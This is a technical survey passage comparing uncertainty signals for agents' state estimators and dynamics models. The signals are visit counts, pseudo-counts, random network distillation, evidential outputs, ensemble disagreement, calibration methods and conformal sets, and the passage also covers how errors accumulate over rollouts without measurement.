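Recent work on language models shows that sharing counts can be useful. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching lines of reasoning and favours branches with few visits. Exact counts treat two wordings of the same argument as unrelated branches, so the researchers added a coin-flipping layer to the language model's internal features to produce pseudo-counts. In one example, a new branch got a pseudo-count close to that of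 a branch already explored eight times, because both used the same substitution, while a branch with a different method got a clearly different pseudo-count.

Using these pseudo-counts instead of exact counts during the search raised average accuracy on five mathematical benchmarks by 3.8 percentage points for one model and 2.7 for another. The gain is evidence that the shared counts guide a search better. It doesn't establish how many tries of one branch should count towards another, which an agent would need to know before relying on an estimate.

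### Random network distillation

Random network distillation uses two networks. The target network has fixed random weights, and the predictor learns to reproduce the target's outputs for the states that the agent visits. The signal is the squared difference between their outputs, which is small for familiar states and usually larger for others.

Unlike coin flips, the target's output for a state is the same at every visit, so the predictor can learn it exactly. How quickly the error shrinks depends on the training procedure. In the grid experiment of Lobel and colleagues, this error followed the true counts better than PixelCNN's pseudo-counts did, but with much more scatter than the coin-flipping estimates. At high counts it also fell faster than 1/√n. Prediction error and coin flipping led to similar rewards on the deterministic grid, but coin flipping had a growing advantage as the agent's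 moves were made more random.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved what the error measures in an idealised case. They considered infinitely wide networks, which behave during training like linear models with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel Θ. If such a network starts as the function f₀ and trains to convergence on inputs X with labels Y, it ends as

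f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ (Y − f₀(X)).

The last term corrects the starting function at the training inputs and spreads the correction to similar inputs. What remains of the starting function is D[f₀](x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ f₀(X). The members of a deep ensemble all train on the same labels Y, so the labels cancel when we compare two members. The ensemble's disagreement is the variance of D[f₀](x).

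In random network distillation, the labels are the target's own outputs, g(X). Substituting them into the formula gives a final error of

u(x) − g(x) = D[u₀](x) − D[g](x),

where u₀ is the predictor at the start of training. This is the difference between two independent random functions of the same kind, so its expected square is twice the ensemble variance. Zanger and colleagues proved a more general result. Half the mean squared error of a predictor with m outputs has exactly the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of m + 1 networks. They also designed a special target for which the errors are random draws from a Bayesian posterior, centred on zero, with Θ as the prior's covariance.

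Despite the equivalence, the distillation error and the ensemble variance measure how far an input is from the training data, not how often the agent has visited it. At a training input, the correction removes the starting function completely, so D is zero. Both quantities are therefore zero after one visit and still zero after 200. Adding observation noise to the Bayesian version restores the dependence on visit count. For a state unrelated to all others, the posterior variance is again σ²/(n + λ).

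The proof also assumes the kernel never changes, which means the networks don't learn new features. It assumes a fixed data set and training on all the data at once in infinitely small steps, whereas a reinforcement learning agent keeps collecting new data. Zanger and colleagues checked the result on small networks with 10 training points in three dimensions, and the gap between distillation errors and ensemble variances shrank as the networks became wider. How closely the two agree in an ordinary dynamics model, which does learn features, is an open question.

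### Classifiers that output evidence

Evidential deep learning trains a classifier to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution instead of a single set of probabilities. For each class k, the network outputs non-negative evidence eₖ, and the Dirichlet parameter is αₖ = 1 + eₖ. Ideally, eₖ would equal the number of tries that had outcome k. Case A would then have evidence (100, 100) and case C (0, 0), so a single pass through one network would distinguish them.

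The training data contain outcomes but no labels for the right amount of evidence. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman that minimising a loss in the usual way doesn't give such models well-calibrated uncertainty.

This can happen with a natural loss for an outcome y, the average of −ln p_y over the Dirichlet distribution. The table below gives the average loss for a row with equal numbers of single moves and slides.

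| Evidence for each outcome | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.70 |
| no limit | 0.69 |

More evidence always lowers the loss, because a wide distribution includes probabilities close to zero, which the logarithm penalises heavily. Without a further constraint, training keeps increasing the evidence even if the agent has made only two tries.

Designers therefore add a penalty, such as a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. If the penalty applies to every training example, the loss for a row with observed frequencies fₖ is lowest at

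αₖ = 1 + fₖ/λ.

The frequencies add up to one, so the total evidence is 1/λ, regardless of the number of tries. With λ = 0.01, case B has evidence of 100 for a single move after two tries, and case A has the same total after 200. If the penalty applied once per row, with a weight of 1, the minimum would be at αₖ = 1 + nₖ, which is the exact posterior. But a neural network has no rows, so there is no obvious way to apply the penalty once per state.

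A posterior network fits a density model to its internal features for each class and multiplies the density at the current input by the number of training examples in that class. The product, called the evidence, is large near many training examples and small far from them. It isn't a count, because a density depends on the scale of the features. Doubling the scale of six features divides the density, and therefore the evidence, by 2⁶ = 64. An unfamiliar input also receives high evidence if its features resemble those of training examples.

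Evidential outputs can still be useful for ranking estimates. *Elevator, Escalator or Neither?* (He, Xia and Chan, 2024) uses them in a state estimator that infers from a phone's motion and magnetic sensors whether its owner is in a lift, on an escalator or neither. If no state's confidence passes a threshold, the estimator returns "undecided". Its confidence had an AUROC of 81%, which measures how well it ranked estimates, not whether its evidence matched the amount of training data.

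### Does disagreement fall as the data set grows?

Fellaji and colleagues proved that, for an exact Bayesian posterior, the mutual information measure of disagreement never rises on average when new independent data arrive. A surprising result can still raise uncertainty in a particular case. For example, starting from a uniform prior, the posterior standard deviation is 0.090 after eight single moves. If the ninth try is a slide, the standard deviation rises to 0.111, even though the visit count has gone up.

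They then tested whether practical methods follow the rule. They trained simple networks of several sizes on data sets ranging from 0.5% of the available images to all of them, with each set containing all the smaller ones. For the house numbers and CIFAR-10, the inputs were features from a pretrained network. The table shows how often the average uncertainty fell from one data set to the next larger one.

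| Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Evidential classifier | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100% | 97% | 98% |

On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble's disagreement rose or stayed level more often than it fell. Fellaji and colleagues attribute this to the approximation of the posterior, because mutual information under the exact posterior follows the rule. The evidential classifier did better than expected from the table argument, possibly because larger training sets leave fewer test images unfamiliar, even if the evidence for each familiar image doesn't match a count.

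The proposed remedy is a conflictual ensemble, which has one network for each class. Each network trains as if it had seen one extra example of its own class for every 20 real ones. On CIFAR-10, this raised average disagreement from 0.10 to 0.51 without reducing accuracy, and it improved the detection of unfamiliar images. On images of house numbers, however, the conflictual ensemble was worse than an ordinary ensemble at detecting errors.

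If each ensemble member were a table instead of a network, however, adding artificial examples would not produce the equivalent of a count. The number of artificial examples grows in proportion to the number of real ones, so each member would favour its own class by the same amount after 200 tries as after 2. The falling disagreement in the experiments must therefore come from how the networks learn and generalise.

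Wimmer and colleagues measured the disagreement within ensembles of ten convolutional networks trained on growing shares of two image sets, one of digits and the other CIFAR-10. They used small networks for the digits and much larger ones for CIFAR-10.

| Share of the training data | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.017 | 0.232 |
| 2% | 0.015 | 0.332 |
| 5% | 0.007 | 0.200 |
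| 10% | 0.0045 | 0.152 |
| 50% | 0.0036 | 0.084 |
| 100% | 0.0030 | 0.071 |

On CIFAR-10, disagreement rose and then fell as the amount of data increased, so the ensemble looked more certain with 1% of the data than with 2%. Between 10% and 100% of the data, disagreement fell by a third on the digits and by about half on CIFAR-10, but it would have fallen by 90% if it were proportional to 1/n. These results are averages over many different images, not repeated visits to one state, but they show that a designer can't simply invert an ensemble's disagreement to get the amount of data.

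Uncertainty that declines more slowly can still do so predictably. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that uncertainty usually follows a power law, N^γ, where N is the size of the data set. This held for deep ensembles of five and ten networks and for several Bayesian methods. On a small artificial problem, a curve fitted to the uncertainty measured with at most a few thousand examples accurately predicted the uncertainty with up to a million.

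But the exponent γ varied unpredictably with the design. In linearised networks, uncertainty fell at close to the 1/N rate of Bayesian linear regression. With Monte Carlo dropout and an optimiser that seeks flat minima, uncertainty increased with more data. When Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model, its uncertainty stayed flat however much new data they used, probably because the pretraining data set was so much larger.

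Young gives a theoretical reason for this dependence on training. If the training objective determines the predictions and training continues long enough, disagreement tends to zero even when epistemic uncertainty is unchanged. If many solutions fit a fixed data set perfectly, disagreement is noise from the starting weights, and a training setting determines its size. Practical ensembles fall between these extremes.

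Disagreement from random starting weights also matters to an agent that must decide whether to collect more data. Jain and Bates found that starting weights contributed more to disagreement than the choice of training data did, and they suggest that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting further examples. An agent that treats all disagreement as a sign of too little data may therefore take new measurements when more computation would have helped as much.

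*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports that ensemble disagreement shrinks as a power law as language models grow, and that ensembles are less diverse when their members share more of their training before separating. A designer who wants to convert disagreement into an equivalent count therefore has to fit the conversion to measured data, and refit it after changing the network or its training.

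## Which signal is best calibrated?

Only class probabilities can be compared directly with observed frequencies, because only they are meant to be probabilities of being correct. They are often well calibrated on inputs similar to the training data, or become so after temperature scaling. Ensemble disagreement and visit counts are on other scales, so an agent has to convert them to probabilities first. No signal from a neural network has proved dependable on inputs far from the training data.

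### Putting the signals on one scale

To convert a signal into a confidence, the agent needs past estimates that it later checked by measuring. Suppose it has 300, and 190 of the 200 with low disagreement were correct, as were 60 of the 100 with high disagreement. The agent can give future estimates a confidence of 0.95 when disagreement is low and 0.60 when it is high. The same procedure works for visit counts and for badly calibrated class probabilities. It makes any signal roughly calibrated, at least for estimates similar to those 300, so calibration alone isn't enough to identify the best signal.

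A useless signal can even be perfectly calibrated. The table shows two signals for 100 estimates, of which 80 are correct.

| Signal | Confidence when correct | Confidence when wrong | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 50% |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 100% |

The constant signal is calibrated but doesn't help in choosing which estimates to trust. The overconfident signal is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between 0.98 and 0.99 separates every correct estimate from every wrong one.

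An accuracy–coverage curve shows what such a threshold achieves. The agent accepts estimates in order from most to least trusted, and the curve plots the accuracy of those accepted so far against coverage, the share accepted. For the constant signal, the curve is flat at 80%. For the overconfident one, accuracy stays at 100% until coverage reaches 80%, then falls to 80% as the agent accepts the remaining estimates. The area under the curve summarises it in one number, but also rises with the estimator's overall accuracy, so it fairly compares only signals for the same estimator.

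On the semi-slippery lake, visit counts can rank less accurate estimates above more accurate ones. Suppose the agent makes 100 estimates in case A, where it has 200 mixed results, and 100 at a firm spot, where the ice never makes it slide and all five of its tries moved it one square. Its estimates are right half the time in case A and always right at the firm spot.

| Signal | Case A | Firm spot | Accuracy of the most trusted half | AUROC |
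|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 83% |
| Visit count | 200 | 5 | 50% | 17% |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.035 | 0.124 | 50% | 17% |

The posterior standard deviation under a uniform prior does as badly as the count because it also measures only epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble that reproduced it exactly would do equally badly. Suppose instead that a neural network gives a probability of 0.99 to its predictions for an action the agent has never tried, and only half of them are right, but gives 0.98 to its predictions for a well-tried action, and all of them are right. The result then reverses, and the count has an AUROC of 83% while the class probability has 17%. Which signal ranks errors better therefore depends on whether most errors come from randomness or from missing data.

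Counts are better suited to a different test, which checks whether 95% intervals for transition probabilities, computed from the counts and observed frequencies, contain the true value 95% of the time. The fraction that do is also called coverage, but it is unrelated to accepting estimates. Bayesian intervals pass this test on average over environments drawn from the prior, but may fail it in a particular one. For example, if ice always moves the agent one square, the true probability of that move is 1. The central 95% interval under a uniform prior never contains 1, because it leaves out the top 2.5% of the posterior. After two tries, its upper end is 0.992. The test also requires the true probabilities, which an agent never observes.

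### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) generated data so that they could compare the classifiers' probabilities with the true ones. They drew points on a plane from two overlapping classes whose distributions had known formulas, and trained six classifiers on 250 to 10,000 points. Four used neural networks: an ordinary ensemble, a conflictual ensemble, an evidential classifier and a network with Monte Carlo dropout. The other two were Bayesian methods without neural networks: a Gaussian process, which puts a prior directly on the function that relates inputs to probabilities, and a Dirichlet process mixture, which models the density of each class across the plane.

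All six methods were well calibrated where most of the training data lay, and their probabilities approached the true ones as the data increased. Their uncertainty estimates (the standard deviation of the probability) differed much more from method to method, even where the probabilities were accurate. More data generally reduced the average standard deviation on test points, but increased it for the evidential classifier.

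Grefsrud and colleagues then tested points at distances of 700 to 1,000 from the centre, although few training points lay beyond about 30.

| Method | Probability of the second class | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Both neural ensembles and dropout | about 1 | usually about 0 |
| Evidential classifier | about 1, or noisy around 0.9 | about 0 |
| Gaussian process | about 0.5 | high |
| Dirichlet process mixture | about 0.5, rising with more data | high |

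The formulas behind the two data sets give opposite answers at these distances. The true probability of the second class is practically zero in one and above 0.999 in the other. The networks had no observations at these distances, yet they were confident on both data sets but right on only one. Their spreads were mostly close to zero, whereas a uniform prior updated with a single observation has a standard deviation of 0.24.

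Searching over network sizes and training options didn't solve the problem, because the networks that gave less extreme probabilities far from the training data were also worse on familiar points. The distances are extreme and the theorem about ReLU networks predicts this result, so it is weak evidence of how the methods compare under milder changes.

Researchers have studied milder changes for some time. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues knew of no rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data, so in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) they built a benchmark that measured accuracy and calibration on classification problems. According to Khan and Šiljak, ensembles do comparatively well on the standard benchmarks of this kind, though their uncertainty estimates still get worse as the shift grows.

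Khan and Šiljak also point out that these benchmarks change the inputs but not the rule that connects inputs to outcomes. In their robot experiment, a slippery floor changed that rule. Disagreement fell while errors nearly tripled, so an agent that converted disagreement into a probability using a mapping fitted on the normal floor would have become more confident.

### Calibrating probabilities and disagreement together

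Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, so it can't correct an ensemble that is too cautious on familiar inputs and too confident on unfamiliar ones. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two numbers. If fₘ is the vector of logits from member m and f̄ is the average over all members, the adjusted logits are

[f̄ + c₂ (fₘ − f̄)] / c₁.

The number c₁ is an ordinary temperature applied to each member, and c₂ scales the differences between members. The method then applies softmax to each member's adjusted logits and averages the resulting probabilities. As with temperature scaling, the designer chooses c₁ and c₂ to minimize log loss on a calibration set.

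The table shows a two-member ensemble with two classes, where only the gap between the two logits matters. The members agree on a familiar input and disagree on an unfamiliar one.

| | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Members' logit gaps | 2 and 2 | 0 and 4 |
| Average probability, unadjusted | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| JUCAL, c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = 3 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

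Temperature scaling raises the probability for both the familiar and the unfamiliar input, while JUCAL raises it for the familiar input and lowers it for the unfamiliar one. This is because JUCAL also stretches the differences between ensemble members, which lowers the probability where the members disagree and has no effect where they agree.

Heiss and colleagues tested the method on 12 text classification data sets, using ensembles of 5 and 50 fine-tuned language models. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, JUCAL reduced the log loss by up to 15% and the number of classes needed to cover the true one by up to 20%. On most data sets and measures, five models with JUCAL did better than 50 with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling of the averaged prediction left the ranking of the estimates unchanged, while JUCAL usually improved it. (Their AUROC measures how well the probabilities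 separate each class from the others, not how well they separate correct predictions from wrong ones.)

After JUCAL's adjustment, epistemic uncertainty was lower with the full training data than with a tenth of it on all six text collections for the larger ensembles and on five for the smaller ones. Aleatoric uncertainty showed no consistent trend. A signal that stands in for a visit count should behave this way. But JUCAL can only rescale existing disagreement between ensemble members, so it can't reveal a mistake they all share. The calibration sets in these experiments were also rather large.

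### Which signal ranks errors best?

Few studies compare how well class probabilities and disagreement rank the errors of the same classifier. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, did so on 14 small data sets, such as credit applications and heart disease records. They tested two kinds of classifier, naive Bayes and generative forests (a relative of decision trees), and measured disagreement among ten bootstrapped copies of each.

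They also tested two robustness scores, which measure how wrong a model could be before its prediction changed. Local robustness alters the model's individual parameters, while global robustness alters its whole distribution over inputs and classes. Global robustness depends only on the margin multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the input itself, so it is low for rare inputs, as a count would be. Multiplying the input's probability by the number of training examples gives the expected number of times it appeared, so global robustness is the closest score to a count in the comparison.

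The table shows on how many of the 14 data sets each score had a larger area under the accuracy–coverage curve than the highest class probability did.

| Score | Naive Bayes, full data | Naive Bayes, 50 examples with corrupted features | Forests, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Global robustness | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Local robustness | 8 | 12 | 12 |

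Disagreement was more useful when the training data were scarce and corrupted, as expected of a measure of epistemic uncertainty. But in all three settings, the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, beat the highest class probability more often than disagreement did. Part of the entropy's advantage may come from averaging ten models, because the highest class probability came from only one. Many of the differences are small, and the smallest test set has only about 60 examples.

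For dynamics models, the evidence covers only disagreement. Khan and Šiljak's three models predicted single positions, so they had no class probabilities to compare. For one-step predictions under normal conditions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in the block's position, and it identified the worst quarter of errors with an AUROC of 80%. The correlation arose partly because fast-moving blocks produced both more disagreement and larger errors. With motion held fixed, it was 0.41.

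Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that ensemble disagreement ranks prediction errors only near the training data. For five models similar to Khan and Šiljak's, the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03 when they were random. Adding information about how well the training data supported each prediction made the ranking worse on new families of test cases.

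### A state estimator for fusion plasma

*Robust Confinement State Classification with Uncertainty Quantification through Ensembled Data-Driven Methods* (Poels, Venturini and colleagues, 2025) describes a perception model for a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The plasma can be in a state of low confinement, high confinement or something in between, with rapid oscillations. An expert labelled 302 experimental runs, averaging 1.5 seconds each, and the researchers kept 34 for testing.

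The ensemble has 208 members. Half are neural networks that take a sequence of measurements as input, and half are sets of decision trees that use measurements from a single moment. Different members use different sensors, so the ensemble still works when a sensor fails. The confidence signal is the highest probability in the weighted average of the members' predictions, so it is a class probability even though an ensemble produced it.

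The average calibration error on the test runs was between 1.3% and 2.1%, depending on whether the ensemble contained only networks, only trees or both. Most of the confidences were between about 0.93 and 0.97, and Poels and colleagues warn against relying on the average error alone. Ranking by confidence also worked well, with almost no errors remaining among the most confident 75% or so of the moments.

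The average hides a weakness around state changes. Accuracy dropped sharply within 5 milliseconds of a transition, especially for the trees. Confidence usually dropped too, which is what an agent needs. But in a sample of nine sudden returns from high to low confinement, average confidence stayed high right up to the transition, so an agent would have had no warning that its estimate was about to become wrong.

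Real-time use would be harder than this test, because here the neural networks could use measurements from up to 10 milliseconds after the moment they were classifying. But some of the apparent errors may be the expert's mistakes, since the exact time of a transition is hard to label.

### Sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction can use any of these signals to build a set of possible states that contains the true state with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

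1. Set aside n measured transitions that the estimator did not train on.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the estimate fits the true state badly. With class probabilities, a common choice is 1 − q, where q is the probability of the true state.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new estimate, include every state whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

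With 19 transitions, the threshold is the eighteenth score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every state with a probability of at least 0.30. Probabilities of (0.85, 0.10, 0.05) then give a set with one state, and (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) give a set with two.

The guarantee requires the 19 transitions and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the 20 is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 18. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument doesn't depend on how the estimator works or how good it is.

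When the state is a number such as a position, the score can be the error divided by the ensemble's spread. A threshold of 2.5 gives an interval of 2.5 cm on each side when the spread is 1 cm, and 7.5 cm when it is 3 cm. An agent can use counts in the same way by multiplying the error by √n(s,a), so the interval shrinks as the count grows. If outcomes were random, the guarantee would still hold, but the intervals would be too narrow for noisy actions the agent has tried often and too wide for others.

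Coverage is guaranteed only on average over all estimates. Suppose 95% of the estimates concern familiar actions and have 94% coverage, while the other 5% concern unfamiliar actions and have 14% coverage. The average is still 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90. One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold, with its own guarantee, for each range of visit counts. Each range then needs at least nine measured transitions for 90% coverage, and these transitions are hardest to collect where the counts are low.

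The steps of a trajectory are not exchangeable, because each state depends on the one before. In the plasma test, 34 runs of average length give about 51,000 predictions at 1,000 per second. But neighbouring predictions come from the same plasma and often share the same mistake, so they are much weaker evidence about a new run than 51,000 independent predictions would be. For the same reason, Khan and Šiljak resampled whole trajectories instead of single steps when they calculated their error margins.

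An agent can restore exchangeability by taking one randomly chosen step from each episode, provided that its policy and the environment stay the same. With 34 episodes, it could then guarantee a level of at most 34/35, or about 97%. A learning agent breaks exchangeability in two further ways. Its policy changes, so it visits different states later. It also chooses when to measure, and if it measures mainly when it is unsure, the calibration set contains too many difficult cases.

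### The missing direct comparison

No published study appears to test class probabilities, ensemble disagreement and visit counts on the same state estimator. Among the closest studies, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares several uncertainty scores from one ensemble of dynamics models, such as the largest predicted variance and the largest difference between two members, but does not include visit counts. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) cites experiments from 2022 in which no score of this kind was best in every environment.

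*Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) includes real visit counts. After an agent moved randomly on a 30 × 30 grid for 100 episodes, the uncertainty of its value estimates was clearly highest for unvisited states and roughly decreased as visits increased. But these values estimate future reward, not the agent's state. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise applies ensembles and evidential networks to an agent that predicts returns.

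Any overall ranking therefore has to combine separate studies that differ in more than the signal they test. The class probabilities come mostly from image, text and sensor classifiers, the disagreement results for dynamics models come from simulated robots, and the counts come from small grids. Averaging improves an ensemble's probabilities, so comparing them with a single network's probabilities tests the effect of the extra models as well as the signal. An "unfamiliar" input can be anything from a slightly blurred photograph to a point 700 units from the data. Grefsrud and colleagues also kept only the best of 20 training runs for each neural method, which a designer with less computing time might not be able to do.

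## What happens to confidence after several steps without a measurement?

Most of the comparisons so far tested one prediction at a time, starting from a known state. An agent that skips several measurements must feed each estimate back into its dynamics model to get the next one. A confidence signal calculated in the usual way then covers only the latest step and doesn't account for the possibility that the step started from the wrong state.

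### How errors accumulate

Suppose each step is right 95% of the time, errors are independent and nothing corrects them. The tenth estimate is then right only if all ten steps were right, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Steps since the last measurement | Chance that the estimate is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

A classifier that is perfectly calibrated for single steps still gives its tenth estimate a confidence of 0.95. Under these assumptions, the agent can correct this by multiplying all the confidences since the last measurement. For the tenth estimate to be right 95% of the time, each step would have to be right 99.5% of the time.

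Real errors may not be independent. If the model is right everywhere on 19 lakes out of 20 and wrong everywhere on the other, each step is right 95% of the time on average, and so is the tenth estimate. The environment can also correct errors. An agent that keeps moving left reaches the left edge of the lake wherever it started, unless it falls into a hole first, so a wrong estimate of its column becomes right again.

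For a continuous quantity such as position, the accumulated error depends on whether the dynamics enlarge or shrink existing errors. Suppose the model adds an error of 1 mm at every step. After ten steps the total is 10 mm if old errors stay the same size, 26 mm if they grow by 20% per step, and 4.5 mm if they shrink by 20% per step.

A wrong prediction can also take the model outside its training data, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) reports this for a simulated running robot, whose predicted states grew explosively after about ten steps. Adding layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal features, kept the predictions bounded.

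### Looking up the wrong count

Counts have a particular weakness here because the agent looks up the count for the state it thinks it is in, which may be wrong. Suppose it moves right on ice like that of case A and is equally likely to land one or two squares further on. It guesses the nearer square. It has moved right 200 times from that square but only twice from the farther one, so the lookup returns 200 even though half the time the correct count is 2.

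A frequency table can predict only next states that the agent has already measured, and it favours those measured most often. The estimated trajectory therefore tends to stay on familiar squares even after the agent has left them. Class probabilities and ensemble disagreement have a similar weakness if the agent calculates them for a single estimated state.

Averaging over the belief helps, but the agent has to average 1/√n, where n is the visit count, rather than n itself. The average count for the two squares is 101, which still looks safe. The average of 1/√n is 0.39, which corresponds to a count of between 6 and 7.

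The agent also needs to keep track of low confidence at earlier steps. If the visit counts along its route were 200, 2, 200 and 200, the last count doesn't show that the second step was based on only 2 visits. Carrying forward the smallest count solves this, but doesn't account for randomness. On ice like that of case A, every count can be 200 while the agent's position becomes less certain with each move, and only the belief reflects that growing uncertainty.

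### One belief or several trajectories?

The belief prediction step handles randomness correctly, but it can misrepresent a lack of knowledge. Suppose a long strip of ice either always moves the agent one square per step or always moves it two, and the agent has no idea which. A single averaged model gives both outcomes a probability of 0.5 at every step. After ten steps from square 0, the belief is centred on square 15 with a standard deviation of 1.6. The agent must be on square 10 or square 20, but the belief gives each a probability of only about 0.001.

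The averaged model treats one persistent unknown as ten independent coin tosses, whose effects largely cancel out. An ensemble avoids this if each member follows its own trajectory. The disagreement between members that predict single moves and those that predict slides then grows with every step, and they end on squares 10 and 20 respectively.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) builds such an ensemble from five bootstrapped networks, each of which outputs a mean and a variance for the next state. To simulate a sequence of actions, the method starts 20 imaginary copies of the agent, called particles, from the agent's current state. Each particle draws its next state from one network's prediction.

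They tried two rules for assigning ensemble members to particles. If particles switch to a random member at every step, the strip of ice gives the same misleading result as the averaged model. If each particle keeps its member, the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated. The aleatoric part is the average variance among particles that share a member, and the epistemic part is the variance of the members' averages. With equal numbers of members for each hypothesis about the strip, the aleatoric variance after ten moves is 0 and the epistemic variance is 25. If every member had instead learned that the ice is random, as in case A, the aleatoric variance would be 2.5 and the epistemic variance would be 0.

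On a small grid, an agent could keep an exact belief for each ensemble member and get the same separation without sampling noise. Particles approximate beliefs over continuous states, and the approximation is rough here because splitting 20 particles among five members leaves only four for each.

Chua and colleagues tested planning on four simulated control tasks. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on all but the simplest task, Cartpole. Single probabilistic networks and ensembles without predicted variances came next, and single networks without variances came last. The method of carrying uncertainty forward made only a small difference. But their agent observed the real state and planned again after every action, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method matters when an agent acts for several steps without measuring.

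*Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) also separates the two kinds of uncertainty along a simulated trajectory. Its planner avoids aleatoric uncertainty because it makes the outcome risky, but seeks out epistemic uncertainty because visiting states where it is high improves the model. An agent that can't collect more data has no reason to seek out either kind.

### Recalibrating a dynamics model

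Another approach is to correct the model's probabilities before using them to plan. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) set aside some measured transitions and compare the predicted distributions with them. If the model gives a 90% chance that the next position will be below a certain value, but this happens only 70% of the time, the correction replaces 90% with 70%. A fitted curve makes this correction at every probability level, and the agent refits the curve as it collects data.

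They tested the method on stock control for the 100 best-selling items of an Ecuadorian supermarket chain. The agent used forecasts of the next five days' demand to decide how much to order. Recalibration reduced the total of wasted units and unmet demand by 18%, from 20,506 to 16,793. Waste rose from 1.0% to 2.2% of the units shipped, but shortages fell from 5.4% to 2.8%. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, recalibrating the ensemble of Chua and colleagues halved the experience needed to reach top performance.

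Malik and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model gives the correct value for a policy, averaged over the states the policy visits. But a calibrated model may not help the agent choose between actions, because it can give every action the same chance of a fall, like the constant signal described earlier. Malik and colleagues accept that a useful model must also be sharp, meaning its probabilities are close to 0 or 1 where possible.

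Calibration at one step also doesn't guarantee calibration at ten. Across many strips of ice, half of each kind, the averaged model's 50% forecast for a single move is perfectly calibrated. After ten moves the agent can be in only two squares, but the model gives them a combined probability of 0.2%. Malik and colleagues checked their control models one step ahead. If an agent goes ten steps without measuring, its forecasts need a separate ten-step check, using runs in which it measured at the start and again ten steps later.

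### Which penalty tracks the real error?

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't collect more. Many methods train it on rollouts, which are trajectories simulated by a dynamics model. They reduce the effect of model errors by ending a rollout when an uncertainty score is too high, or by subtracting a multiple of the score from the predicted reward.

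Lu, Ball and colleagues compared six such scores in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used recorded data from HalfCheetah and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In a transfer test, they trained an ensemble on data from one policy and measured its errors on data from others. In an exploitation test, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and kept those whose returns the model overestimated most. They then loaded each state and action from the model into the physics simulator and compared the simulator's next state with the model's.

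The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the squared prediction error, averaged over the data sets.

| Score | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest variance predicted by any member | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between two members' means | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
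| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble variance is the total variance, not just the spread of the members' means. In an example Hopper rollout, it followed the true error more closely than the other scores. Over all the data, the standard deviation did at least as well, and the first two scores in the table did nearly as well.

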